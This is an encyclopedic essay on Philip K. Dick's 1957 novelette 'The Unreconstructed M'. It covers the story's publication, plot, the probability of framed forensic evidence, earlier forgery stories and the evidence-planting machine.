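# Philip K. Dick's "The Unreconstructed M" (1957): a machine that fabricates crime-scene evidence

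## The story and how it came to be written

*The Unreconstructed M* (1957), by Philip K. Dick, is a science fiction detective novelette. A machine two feet long gets into a New York apartment and kills the man who lives there. It leaves blood, hair, cloth, tobacco and the sound of a man's voice, all of which point to someone who was never in the room. The police's identification method, which hardly ever fails, leads them to the wrong man. The machine's owner calls it "the M", for "machine". It is "unreconstructed" because nobody can educate it or correct its morals.

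### Writing and publication

Dick (1928–1982) lived mostly in California. SF Encyclopedia's *Dick, Philip K* ranks him among the most important figures in twentieth-century science fiction, and much of his fame came after his death, through films such as *Blade Runner* and *Minority Report*. In mid-1955 he was twenty-six and known mainly to magazine readers. His first published book, the novel *Solar Lottery*, had just come out as a 35-cent paperback. Anthony Boucher, editor of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, reviewed it that August and called Dick "one of the most interesting new magazine writers". Boucher soon became less enthusiastic, and in an April 1957 notice he complained of haste in the next two novels, *The World Jones Made* and *The Man Who Japed*. Both reviews are reprinted in *Book Reviews from the SF Press*. Dick's literary agents received *The World Jones Made*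 about five months before *The Unreconstructed M* and *The Man Who Japed* about four and a half months after it.

Dick had been writing very fast. *A Philip K. Dick Chronology, 1943* (Lord RC, 2003) gives the dates on which his agents, the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, received his manuscripts. It lists more than thirty stories for 1953, eleven for 1954 and one for 1955. The 1955 story was *The Unreconstructed M*, about 15,600 words long, which the agency received on 2 June.

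That makes it the only short story the agency logged that year, which is not quite the same as the only one Dick had on offer. On 2 September 1955 he wrote to Bill Hamling, the editor of the magazine *Imagination*, to refuse a rewrite of another story. The letter survives on a fan archive's page for that story, *Recall Mechanism*, and it shows that his agent was already handling the piece, although the chronology has the agency receiving it only in 1958. Either way, Dick had nearly stopped writing for the magazines. He later put this down to money: by his recollection a story might bring twenty dollars and a novel four thousand. (He was not always a reliable witness to his own career, so the figures are best taken loosely.)

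Dick most wanted to publish realistic novels with no science fiction in them. He finished one of these, *Mary and the Giant*, in the same month as "The Unreconstructed M". Of the realistic novels he wrote in those years, only *Confessions of a Crap Artist* appeared in his lifetime, according to SF Encyclopedia. He did not go back to short stories in any number until 1963.

*The Unreconstructed M* took a year and a half to get into print. It appeared in January 1957 in *Science Fiction Stories*, a digest-sized magazine edited by Robert W. Lowndes, with an illustration by Frank Kelly Freas. The next printing listed in Author Wars' *The Unreconstructed M*, a list of printings, is from 1980, when Berkley included the story in the collection *The Golden Man*. Dick wrote a note about fakery to accompany the story there. In 1987 it was reprinted in *The Days of Perky Pat*, the fourth volume of his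 *Collected Stories*.

iMusic's *The Unreconstructed M*, a bookseller's page for a 2013 reprint, wrongly gives the date of first publication as 1955, which is the year the agency received the manuscript. Willis, in *The Unreconstructed M by Philip K. Dick is PUBLIC DOMAIN*, found that the form renewing the copyright named the wrong magazine and month (*Other Worlds*, November 1956). Willis concluded that nobody had validly renewed the copyright and that anyone was free to reprint the story. The full text is therefore easy to find online. The American Literature website introduces its copy by describing a future in which "precog" devices predict crimes and a man is accused of a murder that has not happened yet. The story has no such devices, and the murder happens on the first page. The description fits *The Minority Report*, which Dick had sent to his agents the previous December.

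### Interior, banishment and the man in the booth

The story takes place in the twenty-first century, in a city called Greater New York. People have spread to other star systems, but Earth is so built over that it has almost no room for crops. Real coffee is rare, and people can be fined for possessing natural fruit.

The police authority is the Interior Department ("Interior"), which keeps a punch-card file on the whole civil population. It identifies criminals by checking the file against a series of "specifications", each a single fact about the culprit drawn from a trace at the scene. Fingerprints are no longer useful because criminals have many ways to remove or alter them.

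Interior banishes felons by turning them into a stream of charged particles and beaming them at the speed of light to a random, remote part of the universe. The technique, a failed experiment in travel, works in only one direction. By law, convicts get a thousand dollars and a pocket dictionary of local dialects, and they may rejoin society if they make it home before dying of old age. *The Unreconstructed M*, a plot summary on the fan site The World Dick Made, puts the destination in "the far reaches of the solar system", which makes the punishment sound much lighter than it is. The convict in the story does not know whether he is two star systems from home or two million.

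Outside Interior's offices, a thin young man named Harvey Garth sits in a booth under a revolving neon sign that reads BANISH IT! He hands out leaflets and sends his voice straight into the ears of passers-by. He thinks criminals are sick and need education and psychotherapy instead of banishment, and he asks what happens to the people on the planets where Interior dumps them. Edward Ackers, the Interior official running the murder case, finds him funny on some nights and maddening on others. Ackers has been composing a psychiatric indictment of Garth in his head to shut him up for good.

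Halfway through, Dick reveals that Garth believes none of it. A pool of private investigators pays him to sit there and siphon information out of Interior, and the protest is his cover. It is a neat touch that the only person in the story who argues against the penal system is also a fake. His arguments are not obviously bad, and nobody answers the one about the local inhabitants.

### What happens

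At night the M climbs the outside of an apartment building, burns away a window pane and begins planting evidence. It has nearly finished when the tenant, Heimie Rosenburg, comes home. Rosenburg is a small, gentle, well-liked man who worked as a front for Tirol Enterprises, one of two big "slaving" combines that smuggle settlers to distant planets. The M shoots him in the head with an explosive pellet. It drops a burnt match in an ashtray and goes into the kitchen for its last task, and then there are voices at the door.

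Rosenburg had a death rattle, an alarm that goes off when its owner's brain activity stops. A rattle does little to protect anyone, but it usually ensures that the police catch the murderer. Rosenburg's brings a crew into the apartment within seconds, though Dick never explains how they get there so fast. The M has no time to leave, so it folds itself into the shape of a portable television and sits on the kitchen floor.

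The crew find the window gone and nobody there. Leroy Beam, a private investigator who has picked up the same alarm, cannot see how any killer got out so quickly. He notices a television that seems out of place on a kitchen floor, and it shows no picture when he switches it on. The television is the murder weapon. When Ackers walks in, Beam stuffs it into his overcoat. Ackers notices the bulge and asks if he is pregnant. Then a policeman finds some pipe tobacco, and Beam leaves with the television while Ackers is looking away.

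Beam and a technician spend five hours at his laboratory failing to open the television. Its seams are false, a drill breaks on the casing, and the power supply is about seventy times what a portable television would need. At half past two in the morning Paul Tirol, Rosenburg's employer, arrives with a young woman he does not introduce. Tirol says banishment is too good for the killer, who ought to be gassed. He asks to see what Beam is working on, and when Beam puts him off, he shoves past him towards the lab. The television turns back into a metal box, runs across the floor and jumps into Tirol's arms. He escapes with it in a car the woman drives.

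Meanwhile, Ackers sits by the file as the specifications come in. Ten of them narrow the population to seven people, and only one lives nearby: David Lantano, Tirol's great rival in the slave trade. Ackers has been half praying for his card. He takes a large squad to Lantano's mansion and gets him out of bed. Lantano, fat and sleepy, offers him coffee and fruit and points out that a man in his position would have sent somebody else to do the killing. Then his armchair starts sinking through the floor into an escape shaft, and the police cut the building's power to stop it. Lantano guesses at once that Tirol has framed him, but wrongly supposes that Tirol hired a lookalike to do it.

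Beam, who knows about the M, gets further by asking what it cost, which he estimates at around a hundred thousand dollars. He reasons that nobody would build such a machine just to kill Rosenburg, since any thug could have done that for far less. Its purpose must have been to leave the trail of evidence, which leads to Lantano. Beam talks to Garth from a bar near Interior and learns that the woman with Tirol was Ellen Ackers, Edward Ackers's wife. The couple separated the year before, but Edward refuses to give her a divorce because he fears the scandal.

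Beam doesn't much care about saving Lantano. He thinks one of the big slavers was bound to take over the other eventually, and that everybody would be back at work the next day. But he worries that another machine, perhaps already half built, will plant evidence against him. He decides to turn Ackers against Tirol through Ackers's wife, and breaks into the Ackers apartment with a device that imitates a neural pattern, the personal brain signal that locks in this world respond to.

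Ellen fires at Beam through the bathroom door and misses, because he is kneeling to pick the lock. Tirol lies unconscious in the bathtub, where she put him after hitting him on the head and taking the M. She had planned to use it to blackmail her husband, Ackers, into letting her leave. The World Dick Made says she planned to "frame" him, but in the story Beam says "blackmail" and she nods. Dick does not spell out the threat, but it was presumably exposure, since a machine that can fool Interior's method would end Ackers's career. Beam also works out, and she confirms, that she arranged the death rattle, which he had assumed Rosenburg installed in secret. She wanted the police to trap the M in the apartment so that she could collect it later. Tirol came looking for it too, and it has been stuck in its television form since she hit him.

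Beam doubts that the television alone would persuade Ackers, who would have to admit an error that would ruin him. He wants to see where Tirol had the machine altered. Ellen takes him on a two-hour flight to the run-down town of Olum, where they visit a locksmith's shop owned by Tirol's organisation. There she explains that the M began as a plantation watchdog, and Beam finds a carton of its discarded parts, including the plate that carries Rosenburg's neural pattern.

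Then the M comes heavily along the dark passage, cursing in Lantano's voice. Beam had locked it in the aircraft on the roof, but the plate has activated it, and it starts to repeat the murder, planting cloth and blood around the workshop and firing at the bench where the plate lies. When Beam walks towards it, it jams between attacking and disguising itself, and breaks down. He leaves it circling in the corridor and telephones Ackers.

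Dick includes no scene of Ackers accepting the evidence, and no trial. The story resumes with Tirol already on his way into banishment, trying to remember how he got there. He lands on a clay road beside a withered cornfield and passes himself off as a health inspector. He spends most of his money on passage as far as the Betelgeuse system, where he expects to find a branch of his own company. A cab driver there has never heard of it. The local slaving business belongs to one of Lantano's fronts, so the trade that was supposed to carry Tirol home is under his rival's control. He sits on a bench, coughing and short of breath, and blames Rosenburg for betraying him.

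Back on Earth, Ackers has retired on a pension and given Ellen her divorce. In the last scene, Beam sits at Lantano's table and watches him eat. Lantano tells Beam that he could live like this too. Beam thinks about the house, Ellen Ackers and the vacant job at Interior, and cannot tell which of them he wants. He asks whether Tirol left any children, though he is thinking of Rosenburg. Lantano offers him a wax peach, and Beam declines it. Dick later reused Lantano's name for a character in his 1964 novel *The Penultimate Truth*.

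## How ten false traces point to one man

Each time a clerk enters a specification, Interior's file counts the people who still fit. It usually takes nine specifications to isolate one person. The table lists each count Ackers reads in the file room and the act of the M that produced it. The third column gives the factor by which each fact reduces the previous count.

| Specification | People who still fit | Divides the field by | What the M did |
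|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Type O blood | 6,139,481,601 | – | Left a drop of blood on a wrecked video recorder in the closet |
| 2. Shoe size 11½ | 1,268,303,431 | 4.8 | Pressed the outline of a heel into the film of grease on the closet floor |
| 3. Smoker | 791,992,386 | 1.6 | Dropped a burnt match in a clean ashtray |
| 3a. Pipe smoker | 52,774,853 | 15.0 | Laid two grains of tobacco near the piano |
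| 4. Male | 26,449,094 | 2.0 | Played a recording of a man swearing |
| 5. Aged 30–40 | 9,221,397 | 2.9 | The same recording |
| 6. Weighs 200 pounds | 488,290 | 18.9 | The same recording; also bent the steel window frame with exactly 200 pounds of pressure |
| 7. Fabric of clothing | 17,459 | 28.0 | Wedged a shred of cloth in the window frame |
| 8. Variety of hair | 866 | 20.2 | Placed one hair, with its follicle, by the lamp |
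| 9. Owns the weapon used | 40 | 21.7 | Shot Rosenburg with an explosive pellet |
| 10. Colour of vehicle | 7 | 5.7 | Pressed a flake of blue enamel onto the outside wall |

From the second line to the last, the field of suspects shrinks by a factor of about 877 million. The police found the enamel last, although the M had planted it first, because they took their equipment outdoors only after they had finished with the apartment. The M would have left one more trace, but the police came in while it was looking for a water glass. Dick never explains what it was going to do with the glass.

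Adding "male" cuts the field almost exactly in half, which implies that about half of the pipe smokers who take a size 11½ shoe are women. Dick seems to have divided by two, as though sex had no bearing on foot size. This doesn't harm the plot, but Interior makes a more serious mistake of the same kind. Its analysts estimate the killer's weight from the timbre of his voice, then find that the bend in the window frame gives the same weight and take this as support for the first estimate, even though the same machine produced both traces.

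### Ackers picks a card

The traces fit all seven remaining people equally well. Two live on Venus, one in the Centaurus System, one somewhere in Sirius and one in the Soviet Union, and another is in hospital. The seventh is Lantano, who lives a few miles away.

Interior should next look into motive and proximity, which it has to learn from the suspects themselves, but Ackers skips this step. He guessed at the start that the murder might be part of the war between Tirol and Lantano, and by the ninth specification he can almost see the killer, a heavy, youngish man in an expensive tweed suit. When Lantano's card drops out of the slot, Ackers goes straight to the arrest.

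Choosing the man who lives nearby is reasonable, but an address doesn't show where anybody was that evening. Lantano makes this point during his arrest, when he tells Ackers to look at the seven cards again because the man from Sirius must be back on Earth. Lantano is wrong, but his claim is worth checking, and Ackers doesn't check it.

### Guilty or framed

How strongly the ten traces support Lantano's guilt depends on the rival explanation. Such comparisons usually use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a finding if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it.

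Suppose the alternative is that some other person, chosen at random, killed Rosenburg. If Lantano did it and left ten traces, they would match him, so the probability of a match is about 1. Of the 6.1 billion people with type O blood, only seven match on everything else, so the probability that a random one of them would match is about 1 in 877 million. The ratio of these probabilities is therefore about 877 million to one against the stranger, not counting the blood type.

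Now suppose the rival explanation is that Lantano was framed. Tirol set up the M to leave traces that match Lantano, so the probability of a match if Tirol framed him is also about 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about 1, and the traces found in the apartment don't change the odds between "Lantano did it" and "somebody framed Lantano."

More traces of the same sort would not help show whether Lantano was framed. Neither would a motive, since anyone planning a frame would choose someone with a plausible reason to kill. Ackers assures Lantano that he will be able to question each of the ten specifications in turn, but he would still be banished after this seemingly fair process, because each specification would hold up.

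People naturally feel that ten traces can't all be wrong, and *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, gives good grounds for this feeling. It compares one clue that favours an explanation by ten billion to one with ten independent clues that each favour it by ten to one. Taken at face value, the two are equally strong evidence. But a small doubt about whether a clue is genuine removes most of the single clue's value, while each of the ten weaker clues loses only a little.

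*A defense of Columbo* illustrates how much such a doubt weakens evidence with a witness who reports the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes. He throws a die each time and tells the truth unless it comes up six. Seeing a white ball directly would favour one box by about 13 to 1, but hearing of it from this witness favours that box by less than 4 to 1.

Unlike the witness, who throws the die again for each ball, the M planted either all ten traces in Rosenburg's apartment or none of them. The ten traces together are therefore only about as strong as evidence as one would be.

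In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how a shared fault of this kind affects police line-ups. In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time, rates taken from an earlier experiment. They assume that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that every witness at a biased line-up has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start even, confidence that the suspect is guilty rises with the first three witnesses who agree, then starts to fall, and never reaches 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

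Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant if they all found him guilty. In their model, confidence falls back towards even odds, because a biased line-up is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. Signs of a frame hurt the prosecution more than that, because people seldom frame the man who did it, so the signs are evidence of innocence.

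A very complete set of traces can be a sign of a frame. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten kinds of trace a killer might leave. A real killer leaves each with probability 0.5, and a forging machine with probability 0.95. Suppose also that there is one frame for every thousand murders in which the traces lead to the right man. Each trace the police find then multiplies the odds of a frame by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each trace they don't find multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1.

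- With eight traces out of ten, the multiplier is 1.9⁸ × 0.1², about 1.7, and the chance of a frame is about 0.2 per cent.
- With nine, it is 1.9⁹ × 0.1, about 32, and the chance is about 3 per cent.
- With all ten, it is 1.9¹⁰, about 613, and the chance is about 38 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how careless real killers are. If they leave each trace with probability 0.9, the full set multiplies the odds of a frame by only 1.7, which is hardly a reason for suspicion. Dick's twenty-first century seems closer to this second case, since Interior usually finds enough specifications to catch the killer. Ackers therefore has some excuse for not suspecting a frame, because full sets are ordinary in his work and he has never heard of the M.

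### What a trace can prove

Interior's faith in traces was respectable in the 1950s. Edmond Locard, a French pioneer of the police laboratory, is known for the principle that every contact leaves a trace. According to the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, this means that anyone who enters a place adds something to it and takes something away. According to *Spekulative Forensik*, a German study of Locard's book on criminal investigation, he hoped scientific methods would rid police work of the errors caused by the patchy memories, grudges and lies of people being questioned.

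Paul Kirk, a professor of criminalistics at Berkeley, put the case for physical evidence even more strongly in *Crime Investigation* (1953). The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's web page *Trace Evidence Section* opens with the passage. Kirk lists what a criminal leaves behind, including hair, clothing fibres, broken glass, scratched paint and blood, and calls them mute witnesses. Such evidence does not forget and "cannot perjure itself", he writes. "Only its interpretation can err." The M leaves almost everything on Kirk's list, but Dick need not have read Kirk, since any police laboratory of the time looked for the same things.

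Taken literally, Kirk's statement holds true in the story. There really is type O blood on the wiring, and a force of 200 pounds did bend the window frame. The error is Ackers's inference that a man was responsible. But on this defence, what the evidence shows depends almost entirely on interpretation. A planted hair cannot commit perjury, and neither can a forged cheque, because the person who planted or forged it did the lying. In *Evidential Fetishism*, the forensic scientist Max Houck objects to the "mute witness" metaphor for much the same reason. An object cannot by itself show when a contact took place or how the material got there, and the metaphor hides the reasoning needed to work that out.

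Locard's principle also supports Interior's reasoning less than it seems to. The principle is that every contact leaves a trace, but Interior infers contact from a trace. Even if the principle is true, a hair like Lantano's can get onto a floor without Lantano having been there.

The principle works rather well on the M, which climbs the wall on rubber rollers and comes through the window covered in glass dust. It must have left marks of its own, and it certainly carried something away. But Interior's file contains only people, so whatever evidence the police enter, the most they can get back is a person's name.

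### How Beam sees through it

Beam gets to the truth through things Tirol did not intend anyone to find. Nobody in the story detects a false trace by examining it. Beam never tests the blood or the cloth, and he doesn't dispute the specifications.

The first is the timing, which also puzzles the police. One of them checks his wristwatch and wonders how the killer got out so fast, but the search goes on as usual. The equipment scrapes across the carpet for specks, with what Dick calls "a vast nearsightedness", while the murder weapon, disguised as a television, sits on the kitchen floor. When Beam asks why the television is there, a policeman ignores him.

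The television is the first find that is much more probable if Lantano was framed than if he had been there in person. But its blank screen and oversized power supply prove only that a machine was involved, and Lantano could have afforded one too. Beam connects the machine with Tirol when it runs to him, and works out its purpose from its cost. By the time Garth tells Beam that Interior has ten specifications, Beam can see that the M produced all of them.

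The parts in the workshop at Olum finally give Beam evidence he can show other people. They include the neural plate, whose pattern Tirol's people worked out by analysing the lock on Rosenburg's door. The M's second performance, in front of Beam and Ellen, is even better evidence. Anyone who has watched it produce Lantano's cloth and tobacco in a locksmith's shop can doubt the cloth and tobacco from the apartment without finding a flaw in them.

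Beam deserves some of the blame for Lantano's arrest, since he took an object from the scene that could have raised a doubt. Interior also had a recording that could have done so. Rosenburg's hidden sound recorder was running before he came home, and it caught the whole murder. The tape must include what he said when he saw the M, "What are you?", which would be a strange question to ask the fat man in tweed whom the traces describe. The police play back only enough to get the killer's voice. The tape never comes up again, and Dick may not have noticed the clue himself.

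### Two earlier forgeries

Detective writers had used forged evidence long before Dick. In Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Norwood Builder* (1903), the builder Jonas Oldacre fakes his own murder and hides in his house so that a young man, McFarlane, will hang for it. Oldacre had earlier got McFarlane to press his thumb into a wax seal. He takes a mould from the seal, wets it with blood and prints it on the hall wall.

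Inspector Lestrade thinks this settles the matter. Sherlock Holmes agrees that the mark is McFarlane's, but the wall was clean when he examined it the day before, and McFarlane has been in jail since. The case against McFarlane was already so strong that Holmes had almost given up, but Oldacre undermines it by adding the mark.

R. Austin Freeman's novel *The Red Thumb Mark* (1907) is about this problem. Diamonds vanish from a locked safe, and a slip of paper with a thumbprint in blood is found there. The print matches the left thumb of the owner's nephew, Reuben Hornby, down to a scar. A fingerprint expert puts the odds against coincidence at thousands of trillions to one.

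For the defence, the medical lecturer Dr Thorndyke uses photographs and light-sensitive gelatine to make stamps of Hornby's thumbprint. He gives the two police experts a sheet with ten real prints and ten forgeries, and they get every one wrong. They assumed the forgeries would be identical and the real prints would vary, but Thorndyke had deliberately made each stamp from a different print and had Hornby put his thumb down the same way each time.

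Thorndyke then shows that the print from the safe is a forgery. It is slightly too large, and somebody made it with blood treated to stop it clotting. It also has a tiny S-shaped gap, which a loose fibre had left in the print the forger copied from the family album. In his summing-up, the judge makes the likelihood-ratio argument fifty years before *The Unreconstructed M*. He tells the jury that the matching pattern is no evidence that the print is genuine, because a forgery would match too.

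So Dick did not invent the basic idea, whether or not he knew either story. He adds a forgery in ten different materials, with no mistakes in any of them, so Beam can't expose it with a microscope as Freeman's detective does. Dick also changes the purpose of the false evidence. In the earlier stories, the police already have a short list of suspects and the thumbprint settles which of them did it, whereas the M's traces can single out one man among six billion.

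### Why Ackers would not want to know

Lestrade takes the news well. He admits that hanging McFarlane would have ruined his reputation, and Holmes lets him rewrite his report and take the credit. Ackers has more to lose. Beam expects him to go straight on with Lantano's banishment, because an admission would discredit the whole system of identification as well as threaten his job: "It could be fooled; it had been fooled." Beam imagines Ackers deciding that keeping society stable matters more than doing justice to one slaver. Dick doesn't mention the people Interior has already banished, but they make the admission harder. If the method can fail, some of them may be innocent, and nobody can bring them back.

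Houck describes a similar pressure on real laboratories. Police, prosecutors and forensic scientists work together every day to get convictions, and they may suppress doubts about a method such as bite-mark comparison because admitting a flaw would undermine thousands of past cases.

All this is Beam's guess about Ackers, whose own thoughts Dick never gives. The plan to work on Ackers through Ellen also rests on a guess, that he would arrest Tirol first and collect the evidence afterwards. Ackers does give way in the end, but without the scene itself we can't tell whether the machine parts or his wife persuaded him.

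## What the machine was built to do, and how it fails

### A watchdog for plantations

The M was built as a watchdog for big plantations on distant planets, where such machines patrol the land and kill poachers. A machine-tool syndicate on Bellatrix, a subsidiary of Tirol's organisation, makes them. Ellen Ackers explains this to Beam in the workshop at Olum, and most of what Dick reveals about the machine's past comes from her. Each machine has a skin of very hard alloy, which it pushes out around itself like a bubble and sucks back into a reservoir when it is ready to act. The skin takes the shape of a television in New York, but in the wild it would be a rock or a stick. Beam imagines one sitting under moss for years until a human being comes within range.

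Killing a poacher this way is murder, and the plantation owner is legally responsible. The watchdog therefore leaves claw marks and animal blood and hair, matched to the local predators, so that a bear or a wildcat seems to have killed the man.

This forgery is much easier than the one in Rosenburg's apartment, because traces of any wildcat will do, whereas Tirol needed traces that matched one particular man. It also ends the inquiry sooner, since investigators have no suspect's alibi to check.

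The news revolts Beam, who had not much minded the framing of a slaver. Earlier that night he had worried about what would happen "once the idea caught on", but it had already caught on at the plantations. Dick doesn't say how many poachers died, though Ellen talks about the watchdogs as an ordinary product with regular customers.

### What Tirol changed

Tirol sent one of the machines to Olum, where an old mechanic called Patrick Fulton opened it and installed what Ellen calls "a bias against killing people". Rosenburg was the exception, and the machine recognised him by his neural pattern. With anyone else, it would take its protective form.

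So the alteration made the machine much less dangerous to nearly everybody. An unaltered watchdog would presumably have shot the police crew when they came through the door, and Beam after them. Tirol probably asked for the bias to protect the false trail rather than out of kindness. The trail was fake evidence that a man had come to kill Rosenburg and then left, and dead policemen at the scene would have undermined it.

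Ellen's account doesn't mention that the M must also respond to Tirol, since at Beam's laboratory it drops its disguise and runs to him without shooting. It turns back into a television at the moment Ellen knocks him out, which suggests that it had been responding to his brain activity. But it stays a television even though Tirol is soon groaning and calling for help in the bathtub, a short distance away. Dick may not have worked this part out.

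The new disguise was a poor choice because a portable television looks out of place in some rooms, while a rock can lie anywhere in a forest. The M had gone into the kitchen only to look for a water glass. If the police had arrived a minute earlier, it would have turned into a television in the living room, and Beam might have walked past it.

Tirol also reversed the purpose of the design. A plantation owner wants a poacher dead, and the false traces protect the owner afterwards. Tirol's aim was to plant the traces, and he needed Rosenburg dead so that the police would come and find them.

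### Who is to blame

The M was alone with Rosenburg when he died, but people had decided everything it did there. The syndicate built the machine to kill and hide, and made it leave false traces because customers wanted to escape the law. Tirol picked the victim and the man to frame, and Fulton did the work. Somebody at Olum must have chosen the television. With a different plate, the M would have gone after someone else.

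Courts in the story also seem unwilling to blame the machine, since landowners would not need a supply of bear hair if courts did.

Fulton's share of the blame is the hardest to judge. He never appears in a scene, and he may not have known whose pattern he was working with. But he was told to stop a machine from killing people, with exactly one exception, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. Tirol is the only person Dick shows Interior punishing.

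One passage seems to give the machine a share of the guilt. In the Ackers apartment, Beam lifts the television and thinks of it as "the ultimate adversary", worse than an animal and "too stupid to be defeated". He decides that it is "a rock with will", with no qualities except determination.

The will that Beam has in mind is only stubbornness, though the M could perhaps be guilty if it really had a will. He has spent five hours failing to open it, Ellen has spent half an hour failing to make it change, and it is now lying in his hands doing nothing. A good safe is stubborn in the same sense. To blame the M, we would need some sign that it could have held back from killing Rosenburg or had some idea of what killing him meant, and Dick gives neither. Beam is also wrong that the M is too stupid to defeat, because its stupidity leads to its defeat a few hours later.

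The shooting at Olum fits this account less neatly, because nobody chose it. Beam accidentally sets off the M, which fires two explosive pellets in the workshop where he and Ellen are standing. If they had hit Ellen, Tirol would have been guilty of something closer to recklessness than to murder, because he never aimed the machine at her. But he owned a machine that shoots at a signal, and his people left the signal in a cardboard carton under a bench.

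### The title

"Unreconstructed" normally describes people. Americans used it after the Civil War for Southerners who would not accept the new order, and it later came to describe anyone who clings to discredited opinions. Ellen says Tirol calls his device the M to make the point that a machine "can't be educated, morally corrected".

Garth, speaking from his booth, demands education and psychotherapy for criminals. He is only pretending to believe in them, though many people have believed in them sincerely. Neither could work on a killer like the M, because nobody can give it a reason to stop.

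But that does little to weaken Garth's case. He could answer that the M is a weapon and that the criminal is Tirol, whom nobody has tried to educate. Interior banishes him instead of trying. Beam supposes that Tirol planned to blow up the M as soon as it came home.

The title is also slightly inaccurate, since Fulton did reconstruct the M. Using a screwdriver or something like one, rather than psychotherapy, he gave it the aversion to killing that Garth says he wants murderers to have. The aversion applied to everyone except Rosenburg.

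The human characters are harder to alter than the machine. Beam expects Ackers, who has arrested the wrong man, to "go right on in a straight line", a phrase that could also describe a machine. Tirol, stranded in the Betelgeuse system, still blames Rosenburg for the whole thing.

### How it breaks down

The breakdown at Olum happens in five steps.

1. Beam tears the metal foil off a sealed box and spreads the contents on the workbench. They include the neural plate, which emits an imitation of Rosenburg's pattern. The foil had presumably been blocking it.
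2. On the roof, the M picks up the pattern. It drops its disguise, gets out of the locked aircraft and comes down to the workshop. By the only test it has, Rosenburg is alive and in the building.
3. It goes through its routine from the apartment. It plays the recorded curse, pushes a shred of cloth into a heap of wire mesh, produces blood, tobacco and hair, and presses a heel mark into the dust. Then it fires at the bench. The signal continues, so it searches for the plate and fires again, wrecking the wall behind.
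4. Beam walks towards it, holding up Ellen's cigarette lighter. The M backs away and begins to turn into a television, loses the shape and starts again.
5. The television finally appears, and the machine gives a high-pitched squeal. Beam tips it over with his foot. It spins off into the corridor, shedding tobacco, blood and blue enamel, and begins to travel in a slow circle.

In the apartment, the M's two responses happened one after the other. Rosenburg's brain pattern set off the attack and stopped when he died. The police came in seconds later and set off the disguise. In the workshop, the M gets both signals together, and the first one doesn't stop because a metal plate has no brain activity to lose. Distance also seems to matter. The M doesn't react to Ellen as she runs away, and it changes shape only when Beam comes close, as it did when the police approached.

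As the M circles, it builds a wall around itself out of cloth, hair, burnt matches and tobacco, stuck together with blood. Ellen thinks it has gone crazy, but Beam tells her it is trying to hide and will go on until it runs down. That could take a long time, because its power supply is seventy times too big for a television. Its disguise no longer works, so it is using the only other thing it can make, evidence against Lantano.

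The M fools even Beam, who knows more about it than any other investigator. When he hears slow steps and creaking boards in the dark, he pictures a fat, sleepy man in an expensive tweed suit, and when the voice curses, he takes it for Lantano's. He wonders whether Ackers has released Lantano or Lantano's organisation has got him out. Even after he sees the box on the floor by the light of a lighter, he still feels that Lantano is in the room.

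### Why Beam feels no pity

Dick describes the machine's collapse in psychiatric terms. It suffers from "a situation neurosis" and squeals in anguish, and when Ellen calls it crazy, Beam corrects her with the word "regression". He admits that there is something human about its anguish, but he can't feel sorry for the machine.

He has two reasons. First, only relays and tubes are failing, not a living brain. Second, the M fired its first pellet into Rosenburg's living brain, and nobody can rebuild Rosenburg.

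The first reason is sound if Beam is right that relays can't feel. The machine would then not be in pain, whatever noise it makes, and two circuits working against each other would explain the squeal. But Beam assumes that relays can't feel without arguing for it, as most readers in 1957 probably would have.

Beam's second reason has no bearing on whether the M is suffering, since a murderer can be in pain. It is a grudge, and an odd one, because Beam has just called the M a mechanical contraption, and people don't usually resent a contraption for what its owner did with it. But it is also one of the few moments when anyone in the story grieves for Rosenburg. Ackers liked him and Lantano says he had charm, but both then get on with business. Beam, who knew him only by reputation, is the one who thinks about how Rosenburg can't be replaced, unlike the M, which the plantations can always reorder.

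### Another robot going in circles

Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942) also has a robot that gets stuck between two instructions. On Mercury, two engineers send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They need it to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. Speedy doesn't come back, and they find him circling the pool, acting drunk and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

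Asimov's robots obey three laws, in order of priority: they must not harm a human being or let one come to harm, they must obey orders, and they must protect themselves. Obedience ranks above self-protection, so Speedy should have fetched the selenium. But the engineer gave the order casually, which made it weak, and the manufacturer had strengthened the third law in Speedy because he was expensive. A chemical danger near the selenium pool also grows as he approaches. He advances when he is far from the pool, because the order is stronger, and retreats when he gets close, because self-protection is stronger. He ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two are equal.

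Speedy can settle at a point between his two instructions, but the M has to be either a weapon or a television, so it flickers between them and falls apart. The stories also end differently because Asimov's first law overrides the two laws in conflict. When one of the engineers deliberately walks into danger, that law brings Speedy running to save him. The M has nothing above its two responses to resolve the conflict. Fulton's bias sounds a bit like Asimov's first law, but it only determines whether the M shoots or hides.

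None of this shows that Dick had *Runaround* in mind. Two writers who wanted to stop a robot without a fight could easily have had the same idea.

### The machine in *The Penultimate Truth*

Dick used the machine again in his novel *The Penultimate Truth* (1964). It is set in 2025, when most people live in underground shelters and build robots for a war that ended years ago. A small ruling class, led by an old man named Stanton Brose, keeps up the pretence and enjoys the land on the surface. A wartime assassination machine kills Verne Lindblom, who has been forging ancient artifacts for Brose, and leaves evidence implicating Brose. The real murderer is David Lantano, who used the machine. In the 1957 story, Lantano was the man the machine framed.

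Thomas M. Disch, in his afterword to a 1984 edition of *The Penultimate Truth*, described the novel as two early Dick stories spliced together, "The Defenders" and "The Mold of Yancy", but this leaves out the murder. Andrew M. Butler, in his guide *Philip K. Dick*, also counts "The Unreconstructed M" among the sources, as does the critic Frank Bertrand in a 2017 issue of the fan magazine *PKD Otaku*, also titled *The Penultimate Truth*. Butler and Bertrand are surely right, because the novel and the story share both the murder machine and Lantano's name, which is too much for coincidence.

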